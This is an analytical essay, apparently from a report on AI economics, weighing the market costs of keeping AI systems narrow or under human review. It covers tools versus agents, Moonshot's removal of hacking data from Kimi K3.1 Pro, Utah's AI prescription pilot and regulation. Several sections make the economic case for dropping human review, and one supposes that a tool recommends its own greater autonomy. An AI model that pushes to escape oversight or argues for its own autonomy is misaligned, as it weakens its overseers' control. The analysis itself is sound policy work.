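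Many of these applications, including Claude Code, run on general models, so the 56% does not measure spending on specialised models. The estimate also leaves out most of the AI in the profitable companies above, because their customers buy adverts or trade shares and are not billed separately for AI. Meta's advertising revenue alone was about five times Menlo's total.

### Whether these companies refute the loop

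Profitable specialists refute the strongest form of the market-size argument, the claim that every company that keeps its AI narrow falls behind. AppLovin narrowed its business and its profit rose. But general models hardly compete for the work that Meta, AppLovin and XTX do, so these companies' success is little evidence of whether a narrow system can hold a market in office work against a general one. Specialists in office work have shown that they can grow, but not yet that they can make a lasting profit. Profitable specialists are therefore better evidence that the feedback loop has limits than that it doesn't exist.

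A specialist's own feedback loop can also push it to broaden once its first market is nearly full. Drug companies will spend only so much on reaching American doctors, and OpenEvidence is already training models to write medical notes, a market that Abridge and Ambience dominate. Roberts and Wilkins argue in *Harvey's strategic evolution* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession) that Harvey is building a platform rather than a narrow legal chatbot. They see law as a way into other professional services because it connects all the other functions of a business. These companies are adding neighbouring tasks, which is a much smaller step than building a system for every occupation. A specialist in a small market will need to add tasks sooner than Meta, whose advertising market was still growing by more than 20% in 2025.

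Most vertical applications are still too small to contribute much to the feedback loop. If Harvey spent 30 cents of every dollar on rented models, as the contract tool did in the earlier example, it would pay their developers about $120 million a year. It would take more than 500 customers paying that much to provide Anthropic's current annualised revenue of $68 billion. Programming is the exception, since Cursor alone once accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's sales. But Cursor and Harvey have both responded to large model bills by training cheaper models built on open ones. The more a vertical application grows, the more it can save by doing the same, so its payments to general-model developers may rise more slowly than its sales.

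## Why buyers pay for autonomy and what restraint costs

Meta's advertising system picks billions of adverts a day and XTX's system trades on its own forecasts, both without a person approving each decision. These systems are narrow but highly autonomous. Buyers of AI for office work often pay someone to check the results, and the checking can cost more than the AI. In the earlier ten-task example, the system cost $5 a job and checking its work cost $20. If the system became reliable enough to need no checking, a buyer could pay up to $25 a job for it and be no worse off. The seller could then charge up to five times as much without teaching the system any new kind of work.

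Autonomy can also widen the market. If a person does a job for $22, no employer will pay $25 for an AI system and someone to check its work, but many would pay $5 for the system alone.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that AI could be very useful without acting on its own. His example in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. In his terms, a *tool* works out which action would best serve some aim and reports the result, while an *agent* goes on to take that action. The distinction concerns autonomy rather than generality. Karnofsky thought that even an AI with general intelligence could run as a tool, and that this would be far safer.

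Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that buyers will not settle for advice. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, preferably without driving. A trading firm wants profits rather than excellent advice on which shares to hold for a few microseconds. Competition will therefore favour whoever lets the AI act.

A system administrator describes the same progression on a small scale in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's full critique. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question, then, once the answers prove reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this safely took "many errors", and the programs still cause surprises.

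### How human review limits speed

Human review is often one of the weak links that Jones describes. If an AI system writes a report in 30 minutes and a person takes another 30 to review it, faster AI can at most double the firm's speed. If the review takes six minutes of that hour, the limit is a tenfold speedup. Gwern applies this reasoning to a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision.

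The benefit of removing the reviewer also grows as the AI improves:

| Speed of the AI | Time with a 30-minute review | Time without review | Gain in speed from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 30.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 101 times |

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, including a six-minute review. Dropping the review at first shortens the task only to 54 minutes. Once the AI works 100 times faster, dropping the review makes the whole task about 12 times faster.

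These figures measure how long one report takes, which matters a great deal in trading. In most office work, a firm can hire ten reviewers and finish ten times as many reports a day, so the reviewer is mainly a cost. At $60 an hour, the longer review adds $30 to each report and the shorter one adds $6. Speed becomes a problem again when reviewers are scarce. Gwern's example is the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

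People can also supervise work without delaying it. If a reviewer checks one report in ten after it has gone out, the average review time per report falls from 30 minutes to three and no client has to wait. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes a similar point about basic AI research, where people can set goals and watch for danger from outside the process. He expects many products that act directly on the world to need closer human involvement. Checking afterward may be enough to recover an overpaid invoice, but it can't reverse a missile launch.

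### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to give advice, in which case it performs as well as a tool. When an action would help, the agent can take it and do better. Gwern adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to make up for losses from experimenting.

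The proof holds for a system that knows when acting would be a mistake, but a buyer also has to pay for the system's errors. Suppose checking a payment costs $5, the AI gets one payment in 100 wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. If a wrong payment costs $200, review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $200 = $1.60 per payment, so the firm saves $3.40 by dropping it. If a wrong payment costs $20,000, review prevents an average loss of $160, far more than the $5 it costs. The AI's error rate would have to fall below one in 3,200 before dropping review saved money. The same agent may therefore be a better buy than a tool for small payments, such as stationery, but a worse one for large payments, such as houses.

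An agent with access to a bank account costs the firm money even on days when it makes no payments. The firm has to protect the account from intruders, keep records of what the agent did and perhaps buy insurance. Liability can also raise the cost of each error, for example if a court treats an unreviewed payment as negligent. The proof leaves these costs out because it compares only the two systems' performance, and the agent can't avoid them by choosing not to act.

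A human reviewer can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Human players used to improve on the programs' choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. In the payments example, suppose the reviewer also wrongly overrules 1% of correct payments. When the AI gets ten payments in 100 wrong, the reviewer fixes eight and spoils about one. When the AI gets only one in 100 wrong, the reviewer fixes 0.8 and spoils 0.99. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the review then does more harm than good, even if it is free.

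Rare, very large failures are a better reason to keep people reviewing decisions. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern attributes the case to competition, because a trading firm with many people checking its decisions would be too slow to make money. But a single loss of that size can wipe out years of savings on review. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of such disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but holds that the pressure to adopt them would remain, which is a more modest claim than the proof and better supported.

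Most of Gwern's examples of this pressure, including trading software, military drones and YouTube's recommendations, are narrow systems. They are good evidence that buyers want autonomy but provide little evidence about whether buyers want breadth. Autonomy and breadth are more closely connected in office work, because a job combines different kinds of tasks and an agent that replaces a reviewer has to handle the unusual cases the reviewer used to catch.

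### Where the intelligence sits

Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. Similarly, statisticians who can stop a trial as soon as the evidence is clear often need only a fraction of the participants a fixed-size trial would need.

Many of these choices do not require authority over anything outside the task. A legal research system could choose which cases to read next and still need a lawyer's approval to file a document. Gwern doubts that this boundary is firm, since drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic it predicts. Even so, a seller can let a system decide how to find an answer without letting it act on that answer.

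In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) thinks that most of the intelligence can sit in models that are not agents. A large model trained to predict text would supply most of the intelligence for whatever people build on it. In a discussion of the post, he put such a model's share of the total computing at 99.9% for systems like GPT-3.5, with a light "adapter" turning it into a chatbot. Barak accepts that companies will build agents and does not insist on a human in every decision. He expects tools and agents to specialise instead of one replacing the other.

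Developers have since spent much more on reinforcement learning, so the 99.9% figure is probably too high for current models. If it were right, restraint would also be easier to undo. A company that already had a $5 billion base could turn a tool into an agent by spending about $5 million on the adapter. The adapter could also account for a large part of the revenue, because buyers would pay extra to avoid checking the answers.

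A tool might even recommend that it be given more autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* argues that for almost any goal, a clever planner's best plan would be to let the AI pursue the goal itself. Commenters object that a tool with a finite instruction, such as finding a route and then stopping, would have no reason to turn itself into an agent. But a tool asked to find savings in an accounts department could correctly report that the reviewer was the largest expense, which would give the department a reason to let the tool work without review.

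### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler argues that buyers can get everything a general agent offers without anyone building one. He proposes a collection of *comprehensive AI services*, and he means "comprehensive" to be equivalent to "general". Each service does a bounded task, and some develop new services as customers need them. No single job requires every ability, so no buyer needs all of them in one system. An engineering firm could use one service to turn a client's wishes into technical requirements, another to propose designs and a third to simulate them, while its engineers chose among the results. The firm could test each service separately and use one to check another.

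Drexler allows for some autonomy, since some of these services may themselves be agents, but he sees no practical reason to build a single agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals. He also expects people to keep the most important decisions. Competition favours AI control in missile defence and trading, where response time is critical, but a board choosing a company's strategy has time to think. Drexler argues that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A strategy developed slowly can still allow for instant reactions, as American nuclear strategy does after decades of planning.

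AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. Some work is hard to divide among services. To write his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he could not see how several services would share that task. He also thinks one system would be more efficient than several services that need the same abilities. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's strategic advice.

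Buyers will also pay to have the services combined. Ten services form 45 pairs, and each pair might need its own way of handing over work. A coordinator in the middle needs only ten connections. With 20 services, it needs 20 connections instead of up to 190. Ngo points out that a coordinator able to combine services for any new task would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. A company that bought one would have a general agent, with the services as its tools.

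Drexler recognises part of this problem and warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Ordinary product design can have a similar effect. *Delegated agents in practice* argues that the more a company adapts a service to one user's needs, the more the service resembles an agent acting for that user.

But a coordinator doesn't need unlimited authority. It could have a lot of information about a business and pass work between bookkeeping and payroll services, but still need a manager's approval to spend money or start a project. The bidding agents in Qi and colleagues' artificial market had no central coordinator, though they all ran on the same general model.

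That shared model is the main thing missing from Drexler's account. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report, says the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Developers now adapt one foundation model to many tasks, so the abilities that services share have merged, much as Ngo expected. Sellers can still set separate limits on what each service may do. Buyers can now get a general model easily, and have to decide how much authority to give it.

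### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

Sytsma estimates what a whole economy would give up by keeping AI as a tool. His Tool World and Agent World both follow a standard growth model, in which output depends on capital, labour and technology:

Tool World output = K<sup>α</sup> × (A × H)<sup>1 − α</sup>

Agent World output = K<sup>α</sup> × (A × (H + ωN))<sup>1 − α</sup>

K is capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Capital's share of output, α, is 0.35. One agent does the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. Investment in computers increases the number of agents, while the human workforce grows only with the population, by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045.

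In the model, technology improves through research. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while in Agent World agents also do research themselves. The model assumes that tools do not directly help anyone outside research. If a bookkeeper used AI to finish twice as many accounts, the equations would not include the gain, so they probably understate the value of tools.

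Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities:

| World | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few simulations with explosive growth pull up the averages, which is why the mean gap in growth is 3.8 points a year but the median gap is only 2.6. They also inflate the 3.6-fold gap in output. The typical gap in output is much smaller, since an economy that grows by 4.6% a year for 20 years ends up about 1.65 times as large as one that grows by 2%.

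Sytsma calls the direction of the result unsurprising because he assumes that human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World. He also treats agents as perfect substitutes for people, which removes the weak links that would otherwise hold output back. Growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if agents and people needed each other, as studies of current AI suggest they do. He further assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption.

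Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the simulations, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In these simulations, the agents are inefficient and short of computing power. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support, which Sytsma lets vary a thousandfold because evidence is lacking.

The model also implies that partial restraint could give up almost as much growth as complete restraint. When agents make up less than a quarter of all researchers, growth improves only slightly. The explosive growth appears when they make up at least 90%, so a country that let agents do half of its research would still miss most of the gain.

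Sytsma then estimates that the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for its lower output through 2045. The lower figure applies to a very cautious planner, who gives less weight to the small chance of enormous growth. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP. Sytsma considers the threshold through 2045 fairly modest when the alternative might include a catastrophe.

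### What an economy gains and what a firm earns

These are gains in GDP, which can differ considerably from changes in a firm's profit. Suppose an accounting firm saves $3.40 a payment by dropping human review. At first it keeps the money. Once its rivals drop review too, competition lowers the price and customers get most of the saving. A firm that still reviews every payment has to match the lower price, so it earns $3.40 less on each one than its rivals do. Restraint can therefore be costly for one firm even after autonomy no longer brings the industry extra profit.

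The agent's developer is in a similar position. It can charge up to $20 more per job for removing the need to check, but only until another developer offers an equally reliable agent. Autonomy therefore brings money into the feedback loop only while the lead lasts, though the benefit to the economy continues afterwards.

Companies and society also face different losses from the same agent. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year. A company worth $5 billion can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $5 million a year. If the agent saves the company $50 million a year, the company will want to use it even though society would be better off without it. Conversely, a hospital might turn down an agent that would benefit patients overall, because the hospital would be liable for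 the agent's mistakes and insurers would collect most of the savings.

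## Whether deliberately limited systems can survive in the market

The revenue a company gives up by limiting an AI system depends on the kind of limit. A domain limit excludes whole kinds of work. An AI bookkeeper that won't do payroll loses the payroll market, but its seller can still charge full price for bookkeeping. A limit on autonomy leaves every kind of work open but makes each job worth less to the buyer. In the ten-task example, a seller that requires a $20 human check can charge at most $5 a job instead of $25. A limit on dangerous knowledge, such as how to write a computer virus, usually costs the least, because few honest customers need it. The main exception is security firms, which need the same skills as criminals because they break into their clients' networks to find weak points.

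A company can limit the model itself or the product around it. The company can remove a product's limit with a software update, so customers and regulators have to trust it not to. If the model is limited because it never learned a skill, someone has to train it in that skill to remove the limit.

### What the proposals would restrict

In the 2025 essay Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, objects to combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He calls most other AI "Tool AI" and thinks it can provide almost everything people want from AI. His term is wider than Karnofsky's because it can include narrow systems that act alone, such as XTX's trading system.

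Aguirre doesn't expect the market to choose Tool AI on its own. He wants governments to track the computing power that developers use, cap it by law and through the hardware, and make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable for harm. His later essay *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it", so the winner of the race to build them would gain nothing. This argument is stronger for a government than for a company, which could earn money for years from weaker agents that it still controls. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for such measures and has no AI product whose sales could test them.

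In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose limiting only an AI's autonomy. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely claims are to be true, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It could be as general as any other model. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

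The guardrail is the more commercially promising product because it could be sold to people who have already bought an agent. If it replaced the $20 human check with an equally good one for $2, buyers would save $18 a job. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors, so its early research did not have to pay for itself.

Microsoft's version is "humanist superintelligence", which Mustafa Suleyman set out in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants very capable systems that solve particular problems, such as those in medicine, and stay under human control, and he rejects a race to artificial general intelligence. One of his examples, a system that diagnoses difficult medical cases, performed best with a general model from OpenAI. Microsoft has since released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with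 an asterisk)* describes as its answer to big security models. But Microsoft also sells Claude through its cloud, so customers who find its own systems too limited can buy a less limited one from the same company. Microsoft therefore risks little by restricting its own systems.

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) proposes limiting the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to do. A system specialised in this sense can still be very large internally, just as a firm that sells one service may employ accountants, recruiters and salespeople. The paper contrasts this with a definition in a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft, which counted a system as general once it generated hundreds of billions of dollars. By that definition, Google's advertising system, which had $238 billion in revenue in 2023, would be more general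 than any language model. Measuring generality by revenue would also make the market-size argument true by definition.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that generality has advantages. A company that does every stage of a job avoids the cost of negotiating contracts between the stages. A connected set of products, such as Microsoft's office programs, can be worth more to customers than the same products bought separately. *Stein's paradox* provides a statistical argument for generality, because someone estimating three or more quantities, even unrelated ones, can get a lower total expected error by pooling the data than by estimating each one separately.

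They reply that pooling may take far more computing, and that malicious data in one field can then corrupt the results in all of them. Customers of a general system also share its failures. When foreign hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud email in 2023, they may have endangered all of its customers. These are good reasons for a buyer or a government to prefer specialised systems, but a seller has a reason to specialise only if customers notice the risks and pay to avoid them. Hoang's own association, Tournesol, runs a specialised service that recommends videos using volunteers' ratings, but it doesn't have to make a profit.

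### Moonshot's cut to hacking skills

Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models that Cursor and Harvey built on, tried limiting the knowledge of a model that competes with the best. Kimi K3.1 Pro got steadily better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the coding data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

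Moonshot then compared the result with a version that had kept the material. Each model received a short hint and the source code of a program, such as the Linux kernel, that had a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for two other models on the test.

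| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cut | 90.5% |

The new model would have gained about 57 points over K3, and the cut removed 9.5 of them, or a sixth. K3's low score is plausible, since British and American government testers also found it weak at hacking. They scored it at 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

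Moonshot had a good reason to remove the data instead of training the model to refuse. Users can quickly strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, as Forkast notes in its coverage of K3, whereas restoring a missing skill takes some work. But most of the skill survived, probably because a model that understands operating systems well enough to repair them can also work out how to attack them. This transfer between skills helps developers broaden a model cheaply, but it also makes any one skill hard to keep out.

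The cut seems to have hurt Moonshot little in the market. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Amazon's Ergo with 323. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. On a test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its price as $10 per million tokens of output, half that of Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Moonshot therefore charges less than Anthropic for a model of similar ability, though we can't tell from prices alone whether the cut is part of the reason.

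A model can also lead an index without earning its developer much. If its weights are open, other companies can run it and sell access to it. Moonshot tried to recover some of the revenue from those sales through K3's licence, which requires certain businesses that sell access to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

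The case is also weak evidence about larger limits, because Moonshot removed part of one skill while broadening the model in every other direction. Kimi's announcement describes joint training across "hundreds of downstream domains", with gains in all of them. A developer that gave up a tenth of its model's programming ability would probably lose far more customers.

Moonshot also did not promise to hold hacking ability at a fixed level. It said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, the permitted level rises whenever the closed models improve. The restraint may not have been entirely voluntary. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that about a week before the announcement, China proposed to ban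 exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict tools that find security flaws.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health used a limit to enter a market that the law had closed, whereas Moonshot gave up a small part of a market it could already reach. In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The one-year pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). That excludes isotretinoin pills, which work well against severe acne but can cause serious birth defects.

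Nolla's system is very narrow but becomes more autonomous in stages. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. If each review costs $10 of a doctor's time (an invented figure), the first 500 reviews cost $5,000. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month, or about $60 a year. If Utah permanently required a doctor to approve every prescription, and each patient needed one a year, review would take a sixth of Nolla's revenue at that price.

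A general chatbot can tell someone with acne which cream would probably help, but it can't prescribe the cream because state laws reserve that decision for licensed professionals. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's analysis of an earlier Utah pilot, treats an AI that prescribes as practising medicine. Utah can suspend such laws for a company that applies with a specific plan. Its agreement with Nolla (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) covers only the services in the company's proposal. Nolla may not use the exemption to sell anything else, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for medical harm. By accepting a small domain, Nolla got permission for more autonomy than a chatbot with wider medical knowledge has.

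Nolla may not stay so limited. Doctronic, the company in the earlier pilot, is using a limited system as a way into the market and expects to loosen the limits as its safety record grows. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 drugs, excluding narcotics, stimulants and injections (HLTH, 2026). Doctors checked the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% after that. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's Matt Pavelle calls the first list "very conservative" and hopes to add some injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe.

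The pilot is too new to show whether the prescriptions are safe or the business is profitable. At its lowest price, Nolla would need about 334,000 subscribers for a year, or roughly one in ten people in Utah, to cover the $20 million that the earlier examples assumed as the cost of training one speciality.

The case is also weak evidence about whether narrow models can beat general ones. Utah limited the service that patients use, but that service could run on a general model, whose developer could earn a fee for every consultation. OpenAI or Anthropic could also apply for an exemption for an equally narrow service of its own.

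### How rules change the return on a better system

Utah's exemption increases the market value available to a system that accepts a limit, while other rules make it less profitable to build a system without such a limit.

Strict liability, which Aguirre proposes, makes a developer pay for harm even if the developer was not careless. In the earlier example, a developer spends $3 billion on a point of task coverage, earns $9 billion from it and reinvests half, for a loop gain of 1.5. Suppose insurance against liability claims takes $4 billion of the $9 billion. The developer then reinvests $2.5 billion, half of what remains, and the gain falls to 0.83. A developer whose narrow systems didn't need this insurance would keep its full gain. But liability alone does little to deter harms that a company could not afford to pay for, so the law would also have to make insurance compulsory.

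The European Union's AI Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The heaviest apply to models the law presumes to pose a systemic risk, including any trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion.

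El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act nevertheless restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on an eye. The timing favours specialists for now, because the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

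The duties on general models may also do little to slow the largest developers. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a general-model startup with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Such a rule would protect the largest general developers from smaller ones more than it would help specialists.

The United States has acted more directly against the most capable models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In both cases, a more capable model reached a smaller market than a weaker one would have.

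Anthropic was earning about $127 million a day that quarter. If the two models accounted for half of this and their users bought nothing instead, Anthropic lost about $1.2 billion over the 19 days. The real loss was probably smaller, since customers could go back to its older models. An executive order from the same month also called for a voluntary arrangement for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Since Anthropic earns most of a model's revenue in its first six months, a review that delayed sales by a full month would take away about a sixth of that period.

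The American measures target a system's capability level rather than its breadth. A developer could respond by keeping its system just below the level that worries the government and adding bookkeeping and payroll, which would make the system more general.

Each limit or rule acts on a particular term of the loop-gain formula:

| Measure | Term it changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a system to one domain | Market value opened by the next point | Falls as the domain fills up |
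| Requiring human approval | Share of the market captured | Falls, because buyers deduct the cost of checking |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Market value opened | Falls slightly |
| Permission for a narrow service, as in Utah | Market value opened | Rises for sellers that accept the limit |
| Strict liability for general agents | Share of revenue reinvested | Falls as insurance takes part of the revenue |
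| EU duties on general-purpose models | Cost of the next point | Rises, mainly for small developers |
| Export controls on the most capable models | Market value opened | Falls once a model passes the threshold |
| A legal cap on computing power | Cost of the next point | Rises steeply near the cap |

### One unrestricted rival

The usual objection to voluntary limits is that a single rival can undo them. If one developer requires human approval and another doesn't, buyers who want to avoid the $20 check will go to the second. The first then has less money for its next model, which will be worse as well as more restricted.

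A modest loss of revenue can matter because the loop compounds it. Suppose an unrestricted developer has a loop gain of 1.1, and a limit costs an otherwise identical competitor 10% of its revenue, which lowers its gain to 0.99. After ten rounds, the unrestricted developer is investing 2.6 times as much as at the start, while the limited one is investing about 10% less. If the limit costs only 1% of revenue, the competitor's gain is 1.089 and its investment still grows 2.3-fold. A developer can therefore afford a limit that costs very little. Moonshot's cut appears to be such a limit, since programmers got nearly the same model.

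A limit can also survive if customers pay for the assurance it gives them. Hospitals and law firms already do, because they are held responsible for the mistakes of the AI they use. But customers will rarely pay for a limit that only protects other people, and those limits are often the most important for public safety. For example, a company that uses Kimi to write software gains nothing from the model being worse at hacking, since the victims of an attack would be strangers.

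A limited product can sell well even if its limit does very little to prevent misuse, because people can get the restricted skill from another model. Anyone who wants an open model for hacking can download DeepSeek's, which scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. Even if the leading closed developers all agreed to restrict a skill, open models might reach the closed models' present level within months. Raschka estimates that K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind the closed frontier. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models lag by four to seven months and warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

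The objection is weakest where a rule binds every seller. An unrestricted rival can't take Nolla's patients by offering stronger drugs, because Utah's pharmacies need a valid prescription. But American export controls don't bind Moonshot, which published K3's weights in July, a few weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models. Once people have downloaded a model, no government has a checkpoint like the pharmacy counter. Aguirre's cap on computing power would put a checkpoint earlier, at the chips needed for training, but it would work only if every country with enough of those chips enforced it.
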